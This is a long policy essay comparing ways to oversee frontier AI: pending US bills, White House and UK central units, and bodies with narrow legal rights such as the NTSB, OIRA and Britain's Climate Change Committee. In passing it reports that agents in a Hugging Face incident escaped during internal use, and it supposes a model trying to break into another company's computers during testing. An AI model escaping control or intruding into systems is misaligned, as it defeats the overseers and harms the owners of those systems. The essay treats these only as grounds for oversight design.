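The difference between requiring approval for new models and having the power to block them matters especially when the regulator is short of staff. Under MONITOR, which requires approval, a backlog would hold up every new model, including harmless ones. FRONTIER only gives the government a power to block, so models would go through unexamined if there were a backlog. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does under an officially voluntary arrangement.

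FRONTIER lacks binding standards, a gap similar to the first on the British committee's list. The government could block a model as too dangerous without having said in advance what level of danger is unacceptable. A developer would then have good grounds to complain, and perhaps to sue.

SAFE goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before release and also before companies used them internally, the stage at which the agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped. The bill would let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

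That would turn a voluntary tester into an enforcer, which worries people who think engineers speak freely only to officials who cannot punish their employer. SAFE's sponsors can reasonably reply that evaluators who work inside a company see much for themselves and depend less on what its engineers choose to mention. American bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks for this reason. But evaluators who spend every day in a company's offices may come to share its views.

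None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The coalition behind ARI's letter had asked for this because it feared Congress would trade strong state rules for weaker federal ones. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress, rather than the states, should take decisive action because AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

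### Slow laws and scarce staff

Congress has been slow so far. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) found no timetable for Senate votes on Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) was already promoting the original FRONTIER Act in July as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

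Britain has hardly moved faster. In 2024 the Commons science committee said the next government should decide as a priority whether AI needed its own law. More than two years later, the government had gone no further than a late amendment to a cyber security bill.

Even if Congress passed SAFE, most of it would not take effect for another 18 months. If it passed in March 2027, the standards and evaluators would not be in place until September 2028, and developers would probably have released several more generations of models by then. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

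SAFE gives the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, which is a sensible way to handle the delay. But the secretary would need a reason to use them. For the first year and a half, the best evidence about unreleased models would probably come from CAISI's voluntary tests, the companies themselves or a whistleblower. A regulator with legal powers would therefore at first depend on the same cooperation that its supporters think is unreliable.

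Staffing would be difficult under any of the bills. SAFE would require enough government experts to work inside every major lab. MONITOR and FRONTIER would spare the government some of that hiring by using outside verification organisations, but those organisations would compete with the labs and the safety institutes for the same few people. They would also need to be independent of the companies they check, because developers who could choose and pay their own verifier would have a reason to prefer a lenient one. The British MPs also say that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills.

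### The light-touch objection

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks most of this is unnecessary. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, argues that light-touch rules could address the core concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation. He also points out that members of the new Congress who want stricter regulation will have to get their bills past a president who does not want it.

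The worry about innovation applies much more to licensing than to legal rights to examine models or to stop one in an emergency. A licensing system like MONITOR's could delay every frontier model, while those two rights would burden most companies little more than the voluntary tests many of them already accept. So someone could agree with Cato about the dangers of heavy regulation and still want the government to have both rights.

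The British committee disputes the premise, arguing that AI will spread through the economy only if people trust it, so good regulation would help growth. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but these do not show how much of that gain depends on trust, or whether a regulator would create that trust. People have often adopted technologies they say they distrust.

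Londono's point about the veto is harder to answer, at least for the next two years. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with support from both parties, and so far only one Republican backs it. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, has not signed on to the revised version, though Trahan says she is still talking to him.

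## The case for ministers, councils and task forces close to the head of government

The case for running AI policy from the centre of government starts from the head of government's ability to direct existing agencies without new legislation. A president who would veto a new regulator could still do this, and so could a British prime minister before any bill had passed. These agencies hold many powers relevant to frontier AI, and a small unit backed by the head of government could get them to use those powers together.

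Suppose AISI finds that a new model can break into the software hospitals use for patient records. The health department would have to get hospitals to install a fix, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that answers to the foreign secretary. The business department deals with the developer and may not want to quarrel with it, and the Treasury controls the money. AISI can write to all of them, but each has its own work to do. If the request comes from the prime minister's office instead, officials will probably reply that evening, because the prime minister can sack their minister.

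Burnham used this kind of authority on 30 November, after someone attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he ordered an urgent investigation and asked the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. AISI could only have recommended such a review.

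These units are also quick to set up. Trump signed the accord with six AI companies on 29 September, and the SI Force held its first official meeting 16 days later. Under the SAFE AI Act, most of the new regulator's powers would take effect only 18 months after the bill passed.

All of this works best inside the state, where Burnham can dismiss a minister who ignores him. A head of government has no such power over the chief executive of a company like Anthropic, and has to persuade the company or find somebody who holds a legal power and is willing to use it.

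### Ministers, committees and councils for AI

The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister, Omar Al Olama, in October 2017. He became a minister of state, which in the UAE generally means a minister without a ministry. He has a small office attached to the prime minister's and has chaired a federal council on AI, but other ministries keep their own budgets and powers.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed probably has more influence over advanced AI than any other Emirati. He is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, and he chairs both G42, its main AI company, and the AI council that Abu Dhabi created in January 2024. He could tell G42 to hold back a model, a power that no British or American adviser has over an AI company. But he would be overseeing his own company, so outsiders would have little reason to trust his judgement of its risks.

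Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, took office in May 2025. He relies on officials in the industry department and has no authority over other ministers' departments. In February 2026, after a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, Canadians learned that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. Solomon summoned the company's safety staff to Ottawa and said publicly that their answers disappointed him. Within days OpenAI promised to change how it decides when to alert the police.

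In that case, the minister got an answer, and even a change in behaviour, without the power to demand either. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because people had died, the public was angry, and the government was openly considering legislation. A minister asking for a similar change because of a worrying test score would have had much less leverage.

In Britain, Kanishka Narayan attends Cabinet but heads no department. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes his promise to use "every power at our disposal" and to legislate where necessary. Other ministers hold most of those powers, so he has to persuade them to act. He has had more direct success within government, where two pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its systems.

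Britain also has an AI Taskforce, and the Cabinet Office cites the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020 as proof that such units work. The Vaccines Taskforce was led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, who reported directly to the prime minister, and it did well, securing deals for more than 350 million doses by the end of the year. But it had billions of pounds to spend, and the companies wanted to sell. An AI taskforce that asked a developer to delay a release would be asking it to give up revenue, and would need to offer something other than a large order in return.

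In September the Taskforce gained a security adviser, Jade Leung. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced the appointment but did not mention the Taskforce's size, its budget or any power over departments. At the end of that month Leung stepped back, for personal reasons, from two full-time posts: the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer. Until then one person had linked the testers directly to the prime minister. The government promised to name a new adviser "in due course". Borrowed authority often depends on a particular person in this way, so a change in that person's private life can weaken it as much as an election can.

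Burnham's new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, has a stronger basis for its authority. By long-standing convention, a Cabinet committee's decisions carry the same weight as those of the full Cabinet, and every minister has to support them or resign. If the committee decided that no department would buy a model until AISI had tested it, the health secretary could not quietly buy an untested one. A committee cannot exercise a legal power that Parliament gave to a particular minister, but it can agree that the minister will use it, so its authority within government comes close to line authority.

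In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law creating the AI Strategy Headquarters, a council chaired by the prime minister that includes every other Cabinet minister. It drafts a national AI plan and can ask ministries for information and help. The law sets no fines for companies.

| Body | Staff | Control of money | Power over other departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister of state for AI (UAE) | Small office attached to the prime minister's | None over other ministries' budgets | None |
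| Minister for AI (UK) | Officials in the Cabinet Office and the business department | No departmental budget of his own | None, but he can raise matters in Cabinet |
| AI Cabinet Committee (UK) | Civil service secretariat | None of its own | Its decisions bind all ministers |
| AI minister (Canada) | Officials in the industry department | Some of that department's programmes | None |
| AI Strategy Headquarters (Japan) | Secretariat in the Cabinet Office | None of its own; ministries hold the AI budgets | Can ask for information and cooperation |
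| SI Force (US) | Four leaders who keep their other posts | None announced | None of its own; it reports to the president |

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the SI Force in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform. No statute authorizes it, and the executive order he had signed a few days earlier dealt only with renaming AI. That order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" to Congress, according to ANI's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

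Under its charter, the task force will review AI risks and the government's current arrangements for reporting hacks, breaches and other incidents. It will then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, according to Reuters' *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* (2026). "Existing authorities" means the task force has to work with powers that someone in the government already holds.

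Its four leaders hold several powers through their other government posts. Jay Clayton, the chairman, is director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Emil Michael oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor runs the office that sets hiring rules for federal staff. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The wider membership includes the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the treasury.

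Supporters of central units would choose much the same people. The National Security Agency, which runs the classified tests of frontier models, is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community that Clayton leads. If the agency and CAISI disagreed about who should test a model first, Clayton and Michael could probably settle it quickly. Kupor could make it easier for CAISI to hire engineers. None of this needs a new law, and a testing unit inside the Commerce Department could do very little of it alone.

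The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report should arrive around 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control and accountability of models.

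The force also told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It had no law making reporting compulsory. A company that kept quiet would be gambling that the White House wouldn't find out, or that the president wouldn't be angry enough to act.

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would assess risks while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). He also said that "the risk of not being first is high". An overseer can reasonably care about both safety and speed, and ministers often balance competing aims. But if test results gave reason to delay a release by a month, the person weighing them would also be responsible for keeping America ahead.

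### The accord and its deadlines

Under the September accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. If a model tries to get into another company's computers during a test, the first layer, monitoring and controls, should catch or block it. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor checks again. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all three layers and makes sure that someone fixes the problem. Banks have long used a similar arrangement.

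The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House's list now shows SpaceX in place of xAI, and Microsoft and Amazon are not on it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

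The original text gave no dates. The SI Force set them on 3 December, after meeting the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

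This is an achievement for a body two months old. It has turned a vague promise into one that a journalist can check on New Year's Day by asking each company who its auditor is.

However, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract with a friendly consultancy on 30 December, then ask for the report in 2028. The auditors may also have little to audit against when they start, because the companies have an extra month to write their minimum standards.

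### What could enforce 31 December

Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. If a company had no auditor by January, no court would order it to hire one because of the accord. To enforce the accord, the SI Force would need a power that someone already holds for another purpose.

Ferguson's FTC has the most obvious legal power, because federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. From 2009 the commission used that law to bring dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary sets of rules for moving personal data from Europe to America. An AI company that falsely told customers an outside auditor was checking its models could face a similar case.

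It would be much harder to pursue a company that missed the date and admitted it, because the company would not obviously have deceived anyone. Even a successful case would be slow. A first offence usually ends in a settlement in which the company promises to comply, and fines follow only if it breaks that promise.

Investors could sue too, because Google, Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded and must not mislead shareholders about anything important. Anthropic was drawing up a prospectus to sell shares when it signed the accord, so its lawyers will want any statement about auditors to be true. That may do more to get the deadline met than any threat the White House could make.

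The government is also a large customer. The Pentagon could refuse to buy from a company with no auditor, and Michael would be well placed to suggest it. In early 2026, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of its models. This was strong pressure, but it was used against a company that wanted to keep a restriction. A safety unit that relies on another office's authority can't assume that office will use it for safety.

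The Commerce Department has the bluntest tool, export controls, which it used in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. The commerce secretary is not one of the SI Force's four leaders, so they would have to persuade him or get Trump to do it. Forcing a company to withdraw a model because it was late in hiring an auditor would also look far out of proportion, and the companies know this.

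The six companies will probably meet the deadline anyway. Hiring an auditor costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and none of them will want to be the one that lets Trump down. Meeting the deadline would show that the SI Force can get companies to do something inexpensive and popular. A better test would come if an auditor found a serious problem shortly before a profitable launch.

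The White House may not want to publicise a failure either, because it negotiated the accord and presented it as a success. If one company hired a weak auditor, officials would have to choose between criticising the company and defending their own agreement.

Clayton may allow the industry to go further and set up its own regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. The commission oversees FINRA, the American stockbrokers' regulatory organisation, and approves its rules. FINRA writes those rules, inspects its members and can expel them. Expulsion matters because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. Without a law requiring membership, an AI company could keep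 training models after being expelled.

### The record of White House czars

American presidents have often appointed "czars" to take charge of a single urgent problem. Justin Vaughn and José Villalobos studied these officials in *Czars in the White House* (2015), from the energy czars of the 1970s to Barack Obama's domestic czars. They argue that presidents appoint czars to get around a divided Congress and a sprawling bureaucracy. That fits Trump's position on AI well. The czars' influence depended heavily on the president's continued attention and on the authority that came with the job.

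The 1973 energy crisis allows a comparison between a coordinator without legal power and one with it. That summer, Richard Nixon appointed John Love, a former governor of Colorado, to coordinate energy policy with a small White House office. Love resigned within about six months, complaining that it was hard even to get the president's attention. His successor, William Simon, took over just as Congress had given the government power to allocate oil supplies. Nixon put Simon in charge of using that power, so he could decide how much fuel went where. Simon achieved much more than Love had under the same president, though his legal power was not the only reason, since the oil embargo had also made energy far more urgent by then.

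Tom Ridge had nearly every advantage a czar without powers could hope for. George W. Bush made him head of a new Office of Homeland Security in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Ridge was a friend of the president and had an office in the West Wing, and hardly anyone in Washington wanted to look uncooperative about terrorism. The executive order that created his office let him advise the budget director on how much money homeland security needed, but not decide the amount.

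Bush's next budget nearly doubled spending on homeland security, to about $38 billion, and Ridge agreed a plan with Canada to keep the border secure and open. But his next proposal, to merge the agencies that guarded the border, stalled. It would have taken the Customs Service from the Treasury, the Border Patrol from the Justice Department, and the Coast Guard from the Transportation Department, and the departments' leaders objected.

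By June 2002 Bush had concluded that he needed a proper department, an idea he had earlier resisted. Congress created it that November, and Ridge became its first secretary in January 2003, with line authority over the agencies he had failed to merge. The episode suggests that even a president's friend, during a national emergency, may be unable to make departments give up something they value. It doesn't prove that line authority makes government work well, because the new department had serious problems too, as its response to Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005.

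Unlike Ridge, the drug czar can refuse to certify an agency's drug-control budget. A 1988 law requires federal agencies to send these budgets to the czar's office, which certifies whether they are large enough to carry out the national strategy. If a budget is too small, the czar can reject it and state how much more is needed. In 1997 Barry McCaffrey, then drug czar, refused to certify the Pentagon's budget and asked for about $140 million more. The defence secretary objected, and they settled on a smaller increase.

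McCaffrey could not make the Pentagon spend anything, but he could turn a private disagreement into a formal one that the president's budget office had to deal with, so the Pentagon could not ignore him. This is close to getting an answer, the third of the four steps of oversight. Czars have seldom refused certification, perhaps because they may lose a public fight with a more powerful colleague. Neither the SI Force nor Britain's AI minister has a comparable power over budgets, though a legislature could grant one fairly easily. Such a power would help with departments that neglect AI risks, but it would not apply to developers.

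### Tony Blair's Delivery Unit

The strongest evidence for small central units comes from Britain. Tony Blair set up his Delivery Unit in 2001 because he felt that his decisions were having no effect. Michael Barber, who led the unit, kept it to about 40 people. They tracked some 20 targets, mostly in health, education, crime and transport, but had no authority over the departments responsible for meeting those targets.

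One target was for hospitals to deal with almost all emergency patients within four hours. Barber's team collected figures every week or month and visited hospitals to see where patients got stuck. It also ranked the government's priorities by how likely they were to succeed. Every two or three months Blair went through the results with the responsible minister. A minister whose programme was failing knew that the prime minister would ask about it with the numbers in front of him. The share of patients seen within four hours rose from roughly three-quarters to well over 90% in a few years.

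Some of that improvement was not real. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found in 2006 that hospitals had gamed their targets. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside because their waiting time was counted only once they came through the door. Health spending was also rising fast, which would have shortened waits even without the unit. Still, waits fell a great deal, and the unit probably deserves part of the credit.

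AISI could learn from Barber's routine. Its findings would be much harder to ignore if the prime minister went through them with the responsible ministers every two months, and Burnham's new committee could easily hold these reviews. But Blair's unit had two advantages that AI oversight lacks. Hospitals belonged to a public service, so a chain of command ran from the minister down to the ward. The unit also had a numerical target, while nobody has agreed on a number that would show a model is safe enough.

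### Why councils avoid the hard questions

The departments accepted more money for homeland security but not Ridge's plan to merge their agencies. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf had explained why outcomes like this tend to occur. He studied how federal ministries in Bonn made policy, first with the sociologist Renate Mayntz in the 1970s, and distinguished two ways departments coordinate.

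In negative coordination, one department designs a policy and asks the others whether it would harm them. If they object, the department changes or drops the plan to avoid conflict. In positive coordination, the departments pool all their options and look for the combination that is best for the government as a whole, even if one of them ends up worse off. Ridge's larger budget could pass negative coordination because no department lost by it, but his merger needed positive coordination.

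Suppose officials propose asking a developer for a month's delay so that hospitals can repair their software. The delay would be worth 5 points to the health department and 6 to the security agencies, but the business department would lose 3 because it would annoy an important investor. The government as a whole would gain 8 points. Under negative coordination, the business department's objection is still enough to stop the proposal.

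A council that includes every department may agree on very little, because each added member is another potential objector. If any of ten departments can block a proposal, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of objecting, only about 35% of proposals will survive. Real departments influence one another, so the figure is only illustrative.

Positive coordination could save the delay, perhaps by giving the business department something else it wants, but it takes far more work. If four departments have three options each, the department in charge of a policy can check its own three options with the other three departments in nine checks. To find the best joint plan, they would have to compare 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, combinations. With ten departments, there are 27 checks and 59,049 combinations. Officials don't compare every combination, but they need time and skilled staff to find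 even the promising ones.

To find a good joint plan, departments also have to tell each other what they could do without. But a department that admits it could manage with less money will probably get less, so officials keep this to themselves.

If Scharpf is right, large AI councils will mostly produce strategies that collect what each ministry already wanted to do. They will easily agree on training schemes, research money and data centres, but will tend to put off decisions that create a clear loser, such as who could make a developer wait. Japan's council looks especially prone to this because the whole Cabinet sits on it, though having the prime minister as chair makes it less so.

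The chair matters because of what Scharpf called the shadow of hierarchy. Officials bargain more seriously if they know that someone above them will decide when they can't agree. In the example of the delayed release, the business department might accept a two-week delay if it expected Burnham to impose four. His committee could achieve positive coordination if he attends, comes prepared and is willing to rule against a colleague. But a prime minister is busy, and once he starts sending a deputy, members will soon go back to protecting their own departments.

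The SI Force is better designed than most councils by this measure. Trump can overrule any of its four leaders. But positive coordination only produces the best plan for the goals that the person at the top has set. If those goals are to stay ahead of China and avoid overregulation, four well-coordinated officials may quickly agree to let a risky release go ahead.

Scharpf's idea also helps explain how companies respond. A developer is more likely to keep a voluntary promise if it expects that breaking it would lead to a law. The accord leaves open the possibility of such a law, but Clayton has weakened the threat by promising to prevent overregulation. The February report is unlikely to restore that threat, since the charter asks only for recommendations that the government can carry out under its existing powers.

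## The case for small bodies with a few narrow legal rights

Congress may not create an AI regulator for years, and companies can stop listening to a task force as soon as the president loses interest in it. A legislature could instead keep a small expert unit that cannot give orders but has one or two legal rights. These might be a right to see evidence, a right to an answer, or a place in a process that nobody can skip.

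Supporters think such rights would matter because companies can now ignore a unit with few consequences. If the law required a reply, an executive would have to sign a letter admitting that the company knew about a flaw and explaining why it would release the model anyway. The company's lawyers would strongly object to that letter, because a court would ask to see it if somebody got hurt. Some companies would probably fix the flaw to avoid writing the letter.

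The law could also be short. It wouldn't need to define how much danger is too much, so it would go out of date less easily than a law that sets a fixed threshold. Bodies in transport, regulation and climate policy have had similar rights for many years, with mixed results.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and many serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It had 416 staff in September 2025 and a budget of $145 million that year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It cannot regulate anyone or start enforcement action. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1974, so its investigators do not work for a department they may need to criticise.

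Under the U.S. Code, those investigators can enter an accident site without the airline's permission after showing their credentials and a written notice.

A section of the U.S. Code's *Title 49* also gives the board a right to an answer. When the board sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary has 90 days to state in writing whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none of it. The secretary must include a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The board publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database. The section sets no penalty for a late reply.

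The NTSB has issued 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as "acceptable", according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. That is a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the board grades the replies itself, and a recommendation adopted after 15 years counts as much as one adopted in a month.

Recommendations that an agency resists can also stay open for years without counting as failures. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations acceptably and 12 unacceptably, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Another 197 were still open at the end of that year after transport agencies or the Coast Guard had given replies that the board found unacceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accounted for 60 of them. It had nine acceptable closures that year and six unacceptable ones, a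 success rate of 60%. If the 60 open disputes counted as failures, the rate would be 12%. The 12% rate is too low, since the disputes built up over many years and some will end well, but the 60% rate is too high because it leaves them out entirely.

The duty to respond does not cover airlines or manufacturers. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, which advises all recipients, begins its list of tips with "Please respond." In fiscal year 2025, the board sent 56 recommendations to federal bodies and 39 to private companies. That year it acceptably closed 44 recommendations to federal bodies and 10 to private companies. These figures cannot show how much difference the duty makes, because most of the closed recommendations were older and the duty does not cover some of the federal bodies.

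The board's most prominent recent case shows how little an answer to a recommendation can achieve. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The transportation secretary acted at once on the urgent recommendations the board issued in March. But the board's final report, summarised in the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, found that the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on collision avoidance had contributed to the crash. The board had made those recommendations years before, but the FAA was not required to follow them.

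The final report made 50 new recommendations, 35 of them to the FAA. According to The Air Current, the agency's first formal reply did not commit to carrying out some of these as the board had asked and gave no timetable for them. In May the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told senators that the agency had carried out several and was working on 19. A senator pointed out that the board had approved only two of the actions so far, as reported in AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026).

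Bedford had sometimes chosen a different remedy from the board's. When the board wanted changes to flight charts, he instead stopped controllers from relying on pilots' eyesight to keep helicopters and planes apart in busy airspace, which he thought would work better. He may be right, since an agency that runs an air traffic system every day will sometimes know more than its investigators. A duty to respond still allows the agency to choose a different remedy.

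On 27 July, Homendy (2026) wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps. The next day the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued new instructions for handling the board's recommendations, directing its agencies to answer urgent ones within 30 days and to meet the board at least every quarter. The statute refers to refusing a recommendation, but the department told officials to "identify barriers" to adopting it. An agency that only lists barriers can refuse a recommendation without clearly saying so.

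The board has also asked Congress to turn its advice into orders. In comments on a House bill, NTSB staff suggested that Congress tell the FAA to carry out a recommendation by citing its number, as Congress had done after the investigations of Boeing's 737 MAX. After the DCA collision killed 67 people, the Senate passed one bill in December 2025 and the House passed a different one by 396 to 10 in April 2026, but Congress had not reconciled them by late July, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*.

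### The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs

Most federal agencies cannot publish a significant rule until the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) has reviewed it. OIRA has roughly 50 staff and is part of the White House budget office, which funds it from its own budget.

Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency wants to tighten a limit on air pollution. It sends OIRA the draft rule with an analysis of costs and benefits. OIRA's staff consult other departments, question the analysis and negotiate changes. They normally have up to 90 days but can extend the review. OIRA can then clear the rule or return it with a letter explaining what is wrong. The agency can withdraw the rule at any point. OIRA says its reasons for returning a rule can include weak analysis and conflict with the president's priorities.

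With a staff of fifty, the office has had a lot of influence over rules that other agencies have the legal power to make. It reviewed 449 rules in 2025, about nine for each member of staff, and a review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. The most common outcome is approval with changes, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, and those changes can range from a corrected footnote to a different pollution limit. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 85 draft health, safety and environmental rules that had changed, gone back to the agency or been withdrawn during review, and found that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them.

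This influence belongs to the president. OIRA's review of rules rests on a 1993 executive order, and an agency head who published a rule without that review could lose their job. In September 2011 OIRA returned a draft rule on ozone after Barack Obama had decided against it. In February 2025 Donald Trump extended the reviews to independent commissions that had been exempt. OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark (2025), wrote to them about the change in April in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*. A president could take away OIRA's right to review rules just as quickly, while Congress would have to repeal a right set in statute.

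OIRA also shows that a compulsory step can serve any purpose. Its critics have long complained that it delays and weakens safety rules. A unit with a guaranteed role in decisions about AI could use that role to speed up releases if the government wanted.

### The Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Committee has around 50 staff and a budget of several million pounds a year. The Climate Change Act 2008 created it and gave it the right to a government response in two situations. The first is when the government sets a carbon budget, which is a legal limit on the country's greenhouse gas emissions over a five-year period. Ministers must take the committee's advice before setting the limit, and if they set a different level from the one it recommends, they must publish their reasons. The second is when the committee reports to Parliament on progress, which it does by the end of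 June each year. The government must reply in Parliament by 15 October.

Ministers set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the committee recommended, but they were much slower to adopt the policies needed to meet them. In 2024 the committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emission cuts needed for Britain's 2030 target. Ministers take very little immediate political risk when they set a carbon budget that starts in 12 years' time, but they can lose an election by telling people to replace their boilers. A duty to explain seems to work best when ministers risk little by agreeing with the advice.

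*The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan, 2021) examined parliamentary debates from the decade after the Act. It found that politicians from different parties cited the committee, mostly as a trusted source of information, and often used its analysis to argue for more ambitious policy. An opposition MP who accuses a minister of moving too slowly is harder to dismiss as partisan when quoting an official body's finding that the minister has to answer by October.

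The study measures influence on arguments, which may not change emissions. Britain's emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but the decline began long before the committee existed, and much of it came from replacing coal.

### What the success rates leave out

A body can raise its acceptance rate by asking for less. If the NTSB's staff know that the FAA will never agree to an expensive change, they can propose a cheaper one and count its acceptance as a success. The 60 open disputes suggest that they don't do this very often. It is harder to tell with the Climate Change Committee, which might have recommended tighter carbon budgets if it had expected ministers to accept them.

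A count of returned rules, by contrast, understates OIRA's influence, because agencies know roughly what it will object to and leave that out of their drafts. A developer that knew testers would examine its safeguards might likewise strengthen them beforehand, without anyone crediting the testers.

All three bodies also work alongside someone with line authority. If the NTSB persuades the FAA that aircraft need a new warning system, the FAA can order airlines to install it. The Climate Change Committee advises ministers who can change the law, and the Act binds those ministers too. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful. If no one else had held those powers, the bodies' advice would have mattered much less.

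Britain's AI testers mostly advise developers directly, or ministers who cannot stop a release. Their position is closest to the NTSB's when it writes to private companies, which do not have to reply. The NTSB's 82% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a similar AI body would achieve.

### A duty to respond for AI developers

A law that required developers to respond to AI testers would also have to give the testers a right of access to the models. If developers had to answer publicly for whatever AISI found but could still refuse testing, they would have a good reason to refuse, and AISI could end up with fewer findings for them to answer.

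Suppose AISI has secured access to an unreleased model and finds prompts that make it give useful help with a nerve agent. A second team reproduces the result, and the institute's head certifies it as a serious flaw. The duty could then give the developer seven days to reply, or until the planned release if that came sooner. The 90 days that the transportation secretary gets would be far too long when a release may be two weeks away.

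A named executive would have to sign the reply and state whether the developer would fix the whole problem, fix part of it or reject the finding, with reasons and dates. The reply would go to both AISI and the responsible minister. AISI would publish the finding and the reply, but not the prompts, once the developer had fixed the flaw, or after 90 days if it had not. Security researchers commonly give software companies about that long before they publish a flaw.

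A court would fine the company up to £1 million for each day it failed to answer, and could also fine it for knowingly giving a false answer, but not for disagreeing. An existing regulator would request the fine, so the testers would not have to punish the engineers they work with.

A £1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in £50 billion a year. It would still probably be enough to get a reply, because replying costs even less. The bigger danger is that the company sends an empty reply, thanking AISI and promising to keep safety under review. The law should therefore require the company to address the specific finding. AISI could also publish its own verdict on the reply, as the NTSB does.

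Publication might discourage engineers from mentioning odd results, because a casual remark could end up in an official finding. The rule could limit this by covering only flaws that AISI had reproduced itself and certified as serious, while everything else stayed informal. Even so, some developers would send fewer engineers and more lawyers to meetings with AISI.

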